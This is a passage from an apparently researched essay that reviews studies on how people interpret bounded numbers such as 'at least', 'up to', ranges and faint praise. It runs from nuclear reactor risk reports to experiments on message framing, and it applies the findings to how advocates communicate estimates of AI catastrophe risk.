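Sandia's study gave 100,000 deaths at Salem as a one in a billion case. Thinking that Sandia expected that many deaths was a misreading, unlike doubting that the probability was so low. The NRC's staff heard both kinds of reaction in 1982. Their briefing lists mistaken fears that Sandia had found reactors to be more dangerous than anyone thought, along with doubts about the low probabilities and suspicions that the NRC wasn't being honest about the worst case.

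People had grounds for that suspicion. The AEC had kept the estimate of 45,000 deaths from the public for eight years and released it only under threat of a lawsuit. Nuclear Monitor accuses the NRC of hiding the 1982 peaks in the same way, but this is less convincing, because Sandia's draft was still under review and the NRC could point to about twenty environmental statements and several other published studies with similar extremes. Still, an agency that leaves the largest numbers out of a report because it thinks they don't matter can expect people who find them to think they were hidden.

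The probability estimates also had a poor record. In a dispute around 1970 over how often a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency, the manufacturer General Electric put the chance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, which is at least 40 billion times higher. The NRC gave its estimate of one in a billion in 1982, less than four years after it disowned the overall risk estimate in WASH-1400.

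Other estimates were higher than the NRC's. WTOP's *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2016), a repost of a 1986 article, cites a study that gave 100 reactors a 45 per cent chance of at least one severe accident in 20 years. If "severe" means a core melt, each reactor had a yearly chance of about 3 in 10,000, three times the NRC's estimate of 1 in 10,000. The NRC's estimate implies an 18 per cent chance for the same reactors and period.

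The NRC's staff admitted that the exact probability of a peak was "quite uncertain" but thought no one could reasonably dispute that it was very low. A skeptic can test this with much worse assumptions. Suppose a core melt is 100 times as likely as the NRC assumed, or 1 in 100 per year, and every melt causes a large release. If the chance of the worst weather and wind is still 1 in 10,000, the chance of a peak is one in a million per reactor per year. That is a thousand times the NRC's figure, but with 100 reactors a peak would still happen only once in 10,000 years on average.

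The weather part of the calculation could also be wrong, and the Lewis committee had criticised the weather model in WASH-1400. But it would have to be wrong by a very large factor before anyone should expect a peak. The skeptic's assumptions imply about one large release a year somewhere in the country. Someone who distrusts the NRC's probabilities therefore has much more reason to worry about frequent average accidents than about a peak.

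Lochbaum's critique of reactor risk studies shows that a person can distrust the probabilities without misreading the worst case. He begins by saying that a US reactor accident could kill more people than the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and cites the 1982 figures. In the next paragraph he says that consequences alone don't define risk, and he spends most of the rest arguing that the official probabilities are too low. His position is coherent, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would know only the worst case.

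## What readers infer from "at least", "more than" and "up to"

The history of the reactor studies suggests that people mistake bounds for forecasts, but it doesn't show how often they do it or how far off their guesses are. Psychologists and linguists have measured this with much simpler statements, such as a newspaper report that more than 100 people went to a meeting.

### How close to the bound people guess

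Cummins, Sauerland and Solt (2012), in *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions*, recruited 1,200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person read one newspaper sentence about how many people had attended a public meeting on a new highway. The sentence used either "more than" or "at least", and the number was 100, 110 or 93. Half of the participants guessed the attendance, and the other half gave a range. These were the median answers:

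| Wording | Single guess | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 110 | 149 |
| At least 100 | 101 | 125 |
| More than 110 | 112 | 127.5 |
| At least 110 | 110 | 125 |
| More than 93 | 94 | 100 |
| At least 93 | 93 | 100 |

Most guesses were very close to the bound, especially after "at least". People who read "more than 110" gave a lower top figure than people who read "more than 100", even though "more than 110" is the stronger claim. Cummins and colleagues attribute this to roundness. A reporter who writes 110 seems to be counting in tens, so readers often stop at 120, while one who writes 100 might be counting in fifties or hundreds. One participant explained that "if there was more than 150, the newspaper would say more than 150". Of the 60 people who gave a reason, 25 mentioned a number that the newspaper could have printed but didn't.

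The participants earned two cents each, and a few gave impossible answers, such as 60 to 80 for "more than 100". With those answers removed, roundness still affected the ranges, but its effect on single guesses after "at least" was no longer statistically significant.

More importantly, a reporter can count the people at a meeting, so readers had good reason to think the true number was close to the stated minimum. A speaker who gives a minimum for AI risk may have a best estimate many times higher. If people treated "at least 2 per cent" the way they treated "at least 100 people", they would take the speaker to mean about 2 per cent.

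People seem to interpret climate forecasts the same way. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, points out that "at least 1.5 degrees" of warming could mean any amount from 1.5 up, but listeners will expect something like 1.7. They assume that a speaker with a much larger rise in mind would have named a higher bound.

The choice between "at least" and "more than" has less predictable effects. Teigen, Halberg and Fostervold tested both in 2007, along with the matching upper bounds. By Teigen's account, people told about the distance between two cities inferred narrower ranges from "at least" and "at most" than from "more than" and "less than". With air fares between the same cities, minimum and maximum figures produced the wider ranges. The distance is a single number that the speaker doesn't know exactly, whereas fares vary. An estimate of AI risk is probably more like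 the distance, in which case readers would guess closer to the bound after "at least" than after "more than".

People also use what they already know. *Scalar bounds and expected values of comparatively modified numerals* (Hesse and Benz, 2020) gives the example of an exceptionally hot summer, where people can work out a plausible range from average and record temperatures. Few people have comparable knowledge about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so they may rely even more on the number they are given.

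### Which way a bound points

A reader who guesses a number close to the lower bound can still think the speaker is worried. In *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, Hohle and Teigen (2018) ran three experiments on climate-related forecasts that gave either a lower bound ("over X% chance") or an upper bound ("under Y% chance"). In one task, which Teigen describes in his review, people had to explain a forecast that a glacier would shrink to half its present size. The chance was given as either "over 30%" or "under 50%", and a 40 per cent chance fits both. People who read "over 30%" mostly gave reasons why the ice would melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down.

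Participants also judged that "possible" suited the lower-bound forecasts and "uncertain" suited the upper-bound ones. Hohle and Teigen found that people took the choice of bound as a sign of what the forecaster believed, and sometimes of whether the chance was rising or falling. In an earlier study by Teigen, people expected a warmer day than today when they heard that tomorrow's temperature would be "above" some figure, and a colder one when they heard "below".

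Stating a lower bound, such as "at least a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe", should help an advocate somewhat by making readers think about how a catastrophe could happen. But readers can think of reasons for a catastrophe without finding it probable, and can still guess that the chance is 2 per cent.

The direction of a bound can also make compatible statements look inconsistent. Teigen reports that experts who revised an estimate seemed more consistent to people if both versions said "more than", and seemed to have changed their minds if the second said "less than". An AI researcher who says "more than 5 per cent" in one interview and "less than 50 per cent" in the next could easily seem to have changed their mind too, although a best estimate of 30 per cent fits both statements.

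Lower bounds are also more common than upper bounds, which makes a deliberate one harder to recognise. *Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009) reports three studies showing that people use "more than", "over" and "minimum" more often than the matching upper limits, and consider them more appropriate in a wide range of contexts. This is partly because higher numbers include lower ones. Someone who earns $60,000 has also earned $50,000 along the way. An upper limit works more like a denial, so people tend to save it for amounts that could seem small.

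Teigen gives the example of an academic with "more than 30 papers", which may be praise or may just mean that the speaker doesn't know the exact number. "Less than 40 papers" sounds like a criticism. Similarly, a listener who hears "more than 10 per cent" from an AI researcher can't tell from the words alone whether the researcher argued for a lower bound or just means "about 10".

Readers can treat even a plain number as a minimum. *When Half Is at Least 50%* (Mandel and Kelly, 2024) reports three experiments with 902, 431 and 755 people. In the first, participants read about 1,000 displaced civilians in a war zone. An intelligence analyst judged it likely, or unlikely, that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Participants then estimated the exact number.

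In all three experiments, people estimated more survivors when told it was "likely that half will survive" than when told it was "likely that half will die". Both wordings should produce estimates of about 500 if "half" means exactly half, but the difference is what one would expect if people understood it as "at least half". People who were better with numbers were more likely to answer this way, so it doesn't look like a simple mistake. A forecast that AI will put half of all translators out of work might likewise be taken to mean half or more. But the number in these experiments is how many people live or die, so it doesn't follow that people would also take "a 50 per cent chance" as a minimum.

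### "Up to 47%"

The best-known test of how people read "up to" comes from advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertisements, paid for a study of a window company's claim that its product was "PROVEN TO SAVE UP TO 47%" on heating and cooling bills. *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012) reports on interviews with 360 homeowners in shopping malls in five states.

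Each homeowner saw one of three versions of the advertisement. The first was nearly the original. The second left out the words "up to". The third kept them and added a box at the bottom, which stated that the average owner saves about 25 per cent. The interviewer took the advertisement away before asking questions. The percentages below are shares of the 344 people who could identify the product, except in the last row:

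| | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled a saving of 47%, without "up to" | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Thought that half or more of users would save about 47% | 43.0% | 45.2% | 42.6% |
| Put the average saving at 45 to 50% | 40.4% | 39.1% | 26.1% |
| Put the average saving at 25% | 6.2% | 6.9% | 26.1% |
| Mean estimate of the average saving | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

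About two in five people thought the average saving was close to the maximum, whether or not the advertisement said "up to". The words may have had a small effect on what people remembered, since the gap between 45.6 and 58.3 per cent only just missed statistical significance.

When the FTC released the study, it said that many consumers are likely to believe they will get the maximum, and that advertisers who use "up to" should have evidence that people are likely to achieve the maximum under normal circumstances. "Many" is fair, but the participants who believed this were a minority, and the mean estimate was about ten points below 47 per cent. The mean was almost as low in the group that didn't see "up to", so people were probably discounting the claim because it came from an advertisement.

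The upper limit in "up to" isn't very firm. *The likelihood of upper-bound construals among numeral modifiers* reports experiments in English and Greek which found that speakers can cancel it, but not the limit in "at most" or "less than". Someone can say "up to 50 people, maybe more" without contradicting themselves, but not "at most 50 people, maybe more".

People also produce bounds without being asked for them. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, showed 50 people a bar chart of how long a laptop battery had lasted in tests. The times ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and 2.5 was the most common. Participants completed one sentence about how long it was *certain* the battery would last and another about how long it was *possible* it would last. They could add "at least", "up to", "around" or "exactly". They also did the same task for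 weight loss on a diet and for shrinking jeans.

In all three cases, about three quarters of the participants completed the "certain" sentence with the lowest value, and about three quarters completed the "possible" sentence with the highest. They mostly added "at least" to the first and "up to" to the second. The sample was small and the participants chose from a list, but the pattern was strong. An interviewer who wants an AI researcher's best estimate has to ask for it, because asking what is certain will probably get a lower bound and asking what is possible will probably get an upper bound.

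Emphasising certainty can even lead people to read an ordinary estimate as a minimum. Teigen and Juanchich (2024) compared plain statements with ones the speaker called certain, in nine studies with 2,784 people. Accepting a prize from the European Association for Decision Making, Teigen (2025) said in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award* that people found the plain statements more trustworthy and more exact. Teigen explained that if someone is certain that Jack has two cars, Jack might have three.

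### How people judge a range

People give the ends of a range more weight than they deserve, so stating both ends may not fix the problems with single-bound statements. In *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), 250 Americans read about two geologists who had predicted how far lava would flow from a volcano. Geologist A predicted 25 to 35 km, and geologist B predicted 5 to 55 km. Some participants also read that both geologists considered 30 km most likely. The lava then reached 45, 55 or 65 km, depending on the group.

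Before the eruption, 88 per cent of participants thought geologist A was more certain than geologist B. Afterwards, they rated B as quite correct if the lava reached 45 or 55 km, and much less correct if it reached 65 km. At 55 km, both geologists' most likely value was wrong by 25 km, but participants credited B because 55 km was just inside B's range. Telling participants the most likely value made no significant difference to these ratings.

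A second experiment, with 248 people, addressed the possibility that A had simply looked overconfident by having the geologists state how sure they were. They predicted how far a flood would spread. A gave a 50 per cent chance of 4 to 7 km, and B gave a 90 per cent chance of 2 to 9 km. Both forecasts could come from the same beliefs, and A had allowed an even chance of a result outside the range. When the flood's spread fell outside A's range but within B's, people rated A's correctness at an average of 3.17 out of 7 and B's at 6.06.

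People who work with estimates do this too. *Entirely possible overruns* reports the same test using the costs of a highway project, with employees of a large construction company, students and judges as participants. Their ratings of the forecast dropped sharply once the cost passed an arbitrary maximum. The wording of the upper limit can soften this effect. In another of Teigen and colleagues' volcano and flood experiments, the forecaster said the upper limit "can" happen, and participants then accepted outcomes beyond it as consistent with the forecast.

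These results apply more directly to forecasts of dates and amounts than to the probability of an AI catastrophe, because a geologist can measure where lava stops but nobody will ever measure the true value of that probability. They still show that people readily treat the edge of a range as the point where a forecaster becomes wrong, even if the forecaster has explained that it isn't.

Whether people think the middle of a range is more likely than its ends seems to depend on how they see the range. Teigen's review cites work by Dieckmann and colleagues in which people often treated every value in a range as equally likely. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, tested this with 200 psychology students, who read about yearly rainfall in made-up towns. For example, a town might average 30 inches, with a 95 per cent chance that any year would be within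 12 inches of that. The students then judged the chance of a year within 3, 6 or 9 inches of the average.

If rainfall follows a bell curve, the chance of a year within 6 inches of the middle of the range is about 68 per cent. A student who thought every amount in the 24-inch range was equally likely would say about 48 per cent. Rinne and Mazzocco gave each student four ranges, with chances of 95, 90, 75 and 60 per cent, all based on roughly the same curve. Students more often inferred a flat distribution, or one that was too spread out, from the widest ranges. Students with better maths skills were more accurate overall but also more likely to infer a flat distribution. The students had less than 20 seconds for their estimates and no graph.

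A graph draws people's attention to the middle values of a range. In *What is a "likely" amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) showed people graphs of the possible costs of projects such as a new road, in six studies with 2,228 participants. One graph gave a 16 per cent chance that the cost would be between 100 and 110 million. In his prize talk, Teigen said that 79 per cent of participants called a cost in this band "likely". Few used the word for costs at either end of the graph, although each end also had a 16 per cent chance. Participants also overestimated the chances of the central values. A graph may therefore lead people to give the peak too much weight, though people who see only two numbers may not realise that some values between them are more likely than others.

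### Formats that might help

Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave a risk of AI takeover from about 1 to about 40 per cent, with a best estimate of 5. A reader who saw only the two ends and assumed every value between them was equally likely would put the average at about 20 per cent, four times Carlsmith's best estimate. Giving readers a full range can therefore lead them to overestimate a risk they would otherwise have underestimated.

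People may trust a full range more than a single bound. Teigen's review describes a 2019 study by Howe and colleagues in which participants, who also saw a most likely value, trusted worst-case climate predictions less than complete ranges. But he adds that nobody knows whether people trust single bounds in general more or less than full ranges.

Soares and the Safety Case Forum would both recognise adding a best estimate as a remedy, and the window advertisement is the most direct test of it here. When the advertisement included a box with the 25 per cent average, the share of people who put the average saving at 25 per cent rose by about 20 points, and the share who thought all or almost all users would save 47 per cent fell from 26 to 13 per cent. But nearly three quarters of the people who saw the box gave some other figure for the average, and the group's mean estimate hardly moved.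 Hastak and Murphy don't explain why the mean changed so little.

The layout may explain much of this, because the 47 per cent was in large capitals and the average was in a box at the bottom of the page. An advocate who opens with "my best estimate is 30 per cent" and mentions the floor afterwards makes the estimate more prominent than the floor, and might do better. Listeners also have less reason to distrust a best estimate that isn't part of an advertisement, although some people suspect AI researchers of promoting their own field.

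Several researchers also recommend printing numbers beside words such as "likely", and Teigen agrees that this gives readers a rough guide. Official bodies that write about climate, food safety and military intelligence have published scales that define "likely" as, for example, a 66 to 90 per cent chance. Jenkins and colleagues, whom Teigen cites, advise putting the number first. Pairing doesn't remove every misreading, though. Mandel and Kelly gave people the analyst's probability in words, numbers or both. The format changed how strongly people treated "half" as "at least half", but its effect was small compared with that of the wording.

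The choice of word can matter more than whether a number comes with it. In 1999, Teigen and Brun asked people whether a patient should try a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain", although people understand both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30 to 35 per cent. Of the participants given only a number, 58 per cent recommended the treatment.

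Teigen reported in 2025 that Juanchich and colleagues had found people tend to disregard climate events that scientists call "unlikely", the word the UN's climate panel recommends, but keep paying attention when the same events are described as having a "low probability". Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance could truthfully call it "unlikely" or say there is "a small chance" of it. The second wording seems better if the aim is to get people to prepare.

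It is uncertain how far these findings apply to new subjects. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of earlier reviews on how to explain risks, found that most of them dealt with health and that North American and European studies dominated. It also found that scientific experts, like the public, vary in how well they understand probabilities. The probabilities used in medicine and weather forecasting are usually based on records of past cases, which people who estimate AI risk don't have.

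### When the number came from someone else

The number in a floor on AI risk often comes from a skeptic or a decision threshold. Cummins and colleagues expected people to infer less from such a number. "London has more than 1,000 inhabitants" sounds absurd by itself, but it is a reasonable answer to someone who asks for an example of a settlement with more than 1,000 inhabitants.

The first experiment tested this with 45 English speakers, who read short dialogues. In one, a person asks how ticket sales are going and is told that fewer than 60 have been sold. In some versions, the person asking had already said that they needed to sell 60. With "fewer than", participants guessed numbers further from the bound when it had been mentioned earlier. With "more than", the change was too small to rule out chance. Each participant saw both kinds of dialogue, which may have made the difference harder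 to detect.

Cummins and colleagues showed each of 400 people one dialogue. A salesperson asks how many CDs a customer owns, and the customer answers "more than 60" or "fewer than 60". Half the participants read a version in which the salesperson first mentions that the storage unit holds 60. For "more than 60", the median guess was 70 without that remark and 80 with it, and the median upper end of the range rose from 80 to 100.

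This experiment is the closest of these to an argument about AI risk, because the storage unit's capacity acts as a threshold. People who could see why the customer had picked 60 guessed twice as far above it as those who could not. This suggests that it helps for a speaker to explain where a floor came from, but the guesses were still fairly close to the bound. A guess of 80 is a third above it, while the researcher's best estimate in the opening example was about seventeen times the skeptic's 2 per cent.

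The customer was also just describing a CD collection, not granting an opponent's assumption. Someone who grants a premise is more likely to say "even if the chance is only 2 per cent". This wording has no "at least" or "over" to draw attention to the catastrophe, and "only" may draw attention to how small the chance is. Similarly, Teigen suspects that "the probability is small" emphasises smallness more than "a small probability" does, though he bases this on informal observation. The results for "over 30%" could therefore make a granted premise look safer to use than it is.

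People often see a lower bound without the conversation that produced it. In *Numerical expressions, implicatures and imagined prior context*, Cummins found that participants who see only a fragment of a conversation may imagine an earlier part in which the number had already come up, which affects how they interpret it. But they can imagine the wrong conversation. Teigen gives the example of a climate scientist who answers someone's exaggerated figure for sea-level rise with "less than". Everyone present understands this as a correction, but in a newspaper it can sound callous. A journalist who quotes an AI researcher's "at least 2 per cent" without mentioning the skeptic the researcher was answering omits the kind of information that raised people's guesses in the CD experiment.

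This would be easy to test. One group could read the researcher's whole exchange with the skeptic, and another could read only the sentence that states the floor. Both groups would then guess the researcher's own estimate. If the first group also answered "about 2 per cent", explaining where that number came from wouldn't be enough, and the researcher would have to state their own estimate of one in three.

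## Why a modest claim can lower belief, and when a concession persuades

People who read "at least 2 per cent" may think the researcher means about 2 per cent. If they had thought AI researchers were much more worried than that, the statement will lower their estimate of how worried researchers are, even though the researcher was arguing for concern.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained this sort of inference by supposing that people in a conversation try to cooperate. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, quote one of his rules as "Make your contribution as informative as is required". Listeners who assume a speaker follows this rule expect the strongest relevant claim the speaker can support. If a host says some of the guests have arrived, people conclude that others haven't. Similarly, if a researcher says the risk is at least 1 per cent, people may conclude that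 the researcher couldn't support a claim of at least 10 per cent.

### What a listener should infer from "at least 1 per cent"

Suppose a listener knows that a speaker puts the risk at 1, 10 or 50 per cent, and thinks the three are equally likely. The average is about 20 per cent. The speaker can say "at least" any of these numbers, but only if they believe it. The listener expects speakers to choose the strongest claim they believe 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise to pick evenly among the weaker ones. That gives these chances of hearing each statement:

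| Speaker's belief | "At least 1%" | "At least 10%" | "At least 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The speaker says "at least 1 per cent". By Bayes' rule, the listener should weight each belief by how likely it was to produce that statement. The weights are 1, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3, so the average becomes:

(1 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 50) / 1.3 ≈ 6%

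The statement is compatible with all three beliefs, so a listener who took it literally would stay at 20 per cent. This listener drops to 6 per cent because a speaker with a higher estimate would probably have said something stronger.

Even "at least 10 per cent" lowers the listener's average, to about 14 per cent, whereas a more literal-minded listener would rule out the 1 per cent belief and raise the average to 30. Of the three statements, only "at least 50 per cent" would make the first listener think the speaker was more worried than expected.

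The size of the drop depends on how often the listener expects speakers to make their strongest claim. If the listener expects this 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, the average falls to about 9 per cent. If speakers always did it, the listener could be sure that the speaker's own estimate was 1 per cent.

But suppose a skeptic has just proposed 1 per cent, and the listener knows that the speaker would have used that number whatever the speaker believed. Then all three weights are 1, and the average stays at 20 per cent.

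These averages describe what the listener thinks the speaker believes. The listener's own estimate of the risk changes only as far as they trust the speaker's judgement. An expert's modest claim should therefore lower that estimate more than the same claim from someone who knows little about the subject.

### Faint praise

Harris and colleagues tested this with 95 students at Cardiff University. The students read an application to study mathematics from a fictional pupil, James Driver, and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. They then read a reference. For some students, it said only that James was punctual and always did his best to look smart.

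When the reference came from the teacher who had taught James maths for his final school exams, the ratings fell by less than 8 points from a starting average of 58, or about half a standard deviation of the individual changes. When the same words came from a tutor who met James once a term, the ratings did not reliably change. Students seem to have reasoned that the maths teacher would have mentioned James's mathematical ability if he had any. One wrote that the teacher "left out lots of information about his ability".

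A third group first read the teacher's glowing account of James's mathematics, which raised their average rating to 77.5. The remark about punctuality then raised it further. These students already knew what the teacher thought of James's mathematics, so they had no reason to infer anything from a remark that didn't mention it.

The difference between the teacher and the tutor is less certain than the fall itself. It was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would have narrowly missed significance on the more usual two-tailed test. Each group also had only about 32 students.

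Harris and colleagues' explanation is that readers treat silence as evidence. This makes sense if the referee is more likely to leave out a pupil's ability when the pupil lacks it. They asked the students how likely the referee would be to mention James's ability if he had it and if he lacked it, and calculated from the answers how much each student's rating should change. The predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.43. That is respectable for a model with nothing adjusted to fit the data, but it accounts for slightly less than a fifth of the variation.

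### Expecting the best evidence

If the Gricean explanation is right, weak evidence should backfire only with people who expect speakers to use their best evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins tested this in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, using a game with five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A judge who can't see the sticks has to decide whether their average length is more than 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge says yes, and another wins if the judge says no. Each contestant can see all the sticks but may show the judge only one.

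Suppose the contestant who wants a high average shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, this is slight evidence for a high average. But if the contestant chose the longest stick, none of the other four is longer than 6 inches, and the average is probably below 5.

The 723 participants first predicted which sticks each contestant would show from an example set. About two thirds expected the strongest evidence. Participants then acted as the judge, giving a verdict from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. When the evidence was weak, those who had expected the strongest evidence gave an average verdict of 34.7, which counted against the contestant who had shown the stick. The others averaged 50.1, so the weak stick hardly affected them.

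This is good support for the Gricean explanation, but Barnett and colleagues didn't assign people to expect strong or weak evidence, so the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how much attention they paid. Everyone also answered the question about the contestants' choices before acting as judge, which could have prompted them to think about motives. Of the statistical models that Barnett and colleagues compared, the one based on the Gricean explanation fitted the answers best, but the margin was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

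A speaker might also hold back their strongest evidence to look neutral. Barnett and colleagues think some of the people who expected weaker sticks may have had this in mind. An AI researcher who says "at least 1 per cent" to sound reasonable is doing the same thing, and a listener who suspects this has less reason to conclude that the researcher's own estimate is 1 per cent.

### When people forget the other causes

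Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists then at Brown University, gave a different explanation of why weak evidence backfires. In one of their five experiments, people estimated the chance that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025 (Brown University, 2011). Some had read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than the others, even though a separate group, judging the credit by itself, considered it evidence for wider use of the cars.

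The effect also influenced how people bet. Scharfenberg (2011), in *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*, described an experiment with 98 people about a month before the 2010 elections to the US Congress. They could take $10 for certain, or get $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. On average, the bet pays more than the certain $10 if the chance of a Republican win is above one in three. Some participants read beforehand that a Republican candidate in a close race in Colorado had won a newspaper's endorsement, and they were less likely to bet on the party. (The Republicans did win the House, though that candidate lost.)

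Fernbach and his colleagues think people concentrate on the cause they are given and forget the others. As Fernbach put it, "People take what you suggest and run with it." Someone who reads about the tax credit asks whether $250 would persuade many people to buy an electric car, and decides it wouldn't. If the credit hadn't been mentioned, the same person might have thought of petrol prices or better batteries.

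According to the abstract of their article, reprinted in the forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, their second experiment ruled out the idea that people infer a lack of stronger evidence. A commenter on the post still preferred that idea, arguing that people usually give their best evidence for a claim. Barnett and colleagues don't think the two explanations conflict. The setting probably matters. A sentence about an endorsement in a psychology experiment doesn't come from anyone obviously trying to help the Republicans. An advocate for AI safety is more like a contestant in the stick game, who has a known reason to show the best stick.

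An older result also fits the Gricean explanation. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), whose work Harris and colleagues discuss, found in studies of legal and personal disputes that hearing one side's case sometimes reduced people's confidence in that side. They suggested that people expect a case to meet a minimum standard if someone has chosen to present it, and that a weaker case counts against the side presenting it because listeners assume that side has nothing better.

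The two explanations call for different remedies. If listeners think the advocate has nothing stronger to say, the advocate can explain that the modest premise came from the skeptic. That may not help if listeners have forgotten the other dangers. For example, an advocate might grant that AI will have no goals of its own and argue that a terrorist could still use it to make a weapon. A listener may think about how hard it is to make weapons, decide that the risk is small, and never consider the dangers the advocate set aside. The advocate would also need to name those dangers.

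Sloman pointed out that people can exploit the effect by emphasising an opponent's weakest argument. A skeptic who wants to make AI safety look foolish could quote an advocate's most cautious argument as if it were the whole case.

### Conceding an objection and answering it

None of these experiments involved a speaker who openly conceded a point to the other side. Persuasion researchers have studied such concessions separately, by comparing one-sided messages, which give only arguments in favour, with two-sided messages, which also mention arguments against. A two-sided message may answer the opposing arguments or just acknowledge them.

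In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many such studies. Compared with one-sided messages, two-sided messages had these effects:

| | Message answers the objection | Message only mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility, advertising | no significant difference | higher |
| Persuasiveness, advertising | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Credibility, other topics | higher | no significant difference |
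| Persuasiveness, other topics | higher | lower |

Outside advertising, raising an objection and answering it makes a message more persuasive than leaving the objection out, but raising it without answering it makes the message less persuasive. In advertising, an unanswered objection makes the seller more believable but doesn't make people more likely to want the product. Few studies looked at advertisements that answered an objection.

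Granting a premise can make an argument more or less persuasive. "Even if progress is slow, the risk is still 3 per cent" answers the objection that progress will be slow by showing that a risk remains. "Progress may well be slow, but we should still be careful" makes the same concession without giving a reason to be careful if progress is slow. The first sentence has the same weakness if a listener remembers only the part about slow progress.

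These averages don't guarantee the result in any particular case. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices. The typical effect was a correlation of about 0.10, where zero means that the choice makes no difference. For two-sided against one-sided messages, the correlation was −0.002, based on 107 studies and 20,111 people. It was so close to zero partly because answered and unanswered objections have opposite effects.

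O'Keefe and Hoeken also estimated where the effect would probably fall in a new study. For two-sided messages the range was from −0.277 to 0.273, so the next concession could easily help or hurt by more than twice the typical amount. Specifying a condition, such as the type of audience or message, didn't make the direction of the effect much easier to predict. Across all the choices, they found 52 statistically significant effects under particular conditions, and for 49 of them the range for a new study still included effects in both directions.

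Fundraisers sometimes add that even a tiny contribution would help, another of the 30 choices and one much like "even a 1 per cent risk is enough". In 34 studies, adding a line of this kind had an average effect of 0.222, the third largest of the 30. That is encouraging for arguments from a minimum, but the studies measured whether people were persuaded to contribute, not how much they thought the fundraiser was hoping for. An AI advocate could likewise persuade listeners to act who still underestimate the advocate's concern.

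### Hostile audiences

O'Keefe found little sign that concessions matter most with people who disagree, since the audience's initial position had no substantial influence on whether two-sided messages worked better.

More recent experiments suggest that the strength of people's views matters. *When people hold morally-based attitudes...* (Young, 2021) describes work by Mengran Xu and Richard Petty on gun control and on whether Nazis should be allowed to speak in high schools. The 375 American participants read arguments against their own position. In some versions, the writer also acknowledged a concern on the reader's side, for example that some people might find a Nazi speaker "too much" for high school students.

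People whose views had a stronger moral basis were less open to reconsidering them when the message was one-sided, but not when it was two-sided. But the concession had to show respect for the reader's side. When the writer acknowledged only a weak argument, such as that guns are bad because they make upsetting loud noises, the two-sided message did no better than the one-sided one.

*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2022) extended the finding to strong views on less moral topics, in three studies with 963 people. This doesn't necessarily contradict O'Keefe, because people can disagree with a message without feeling strongly about it, and being open to an argument is a smaller step than accepting it. But in a study about wearing masks outdoors during the Covid-19 pandemic, the two-sided message also increased how often people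 said they intended to wear one.

To persuade a committed skeptic, an advocate should therefore concede something the skeptic cares about. Conceding that robots in films are unrealistic won't impress a skeptic who thinks today's methods can't produce general intelligence.

### Experiments on messages about AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only the size of the risk claimed in a message about AI, but several studies cover related questions.

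The research group AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, when the arguments came with counterarguments, people lowered their estimates of existential risk more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise them, with an average increase of 1.3 per cent. This resembles O'Keefe's result for objections that a message leaves unanswered. But the estimates also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, so such a small average change doesn't mean much.

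In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different dangers from AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The messages differed in subject, so even if people found claims of extinction too extreme, the results can't show whether they would respond better to a 1 per cent chance of extinction than to a 50 per cent chance.

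In another 2025 study, reported by SciTechDaily, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that warnings about existential risk don't distract people from AI's present harms. This gives advocates one less reason to play down the risk, but it doesn't help them choose which number to use.

Some audiences accept very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard University event about the book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median risk estimate afterwards was 70 per cent. These people had chosen to attend, and no comparison group heard a more modest argument. They were also estimating the risk if AI development continued unimpeded, so someone who expected governments to intervene could answer 70 per cent and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

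A modest number can also sound alarming, depending on what people compare it with. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) compared a one in ten chance of catastrophe to a warning from Boeing's head of safety about the next generation of aircraft. Axios thought people outside the AI companies were increasingly hearing such warnings as a safety alarm. This is a journalist's impression, but it is plausible. Hearing "one in ten" would make someone more worried if they had assumed the companies considered their products safe, but it might relieve someone who thought AI researchers expected doom.

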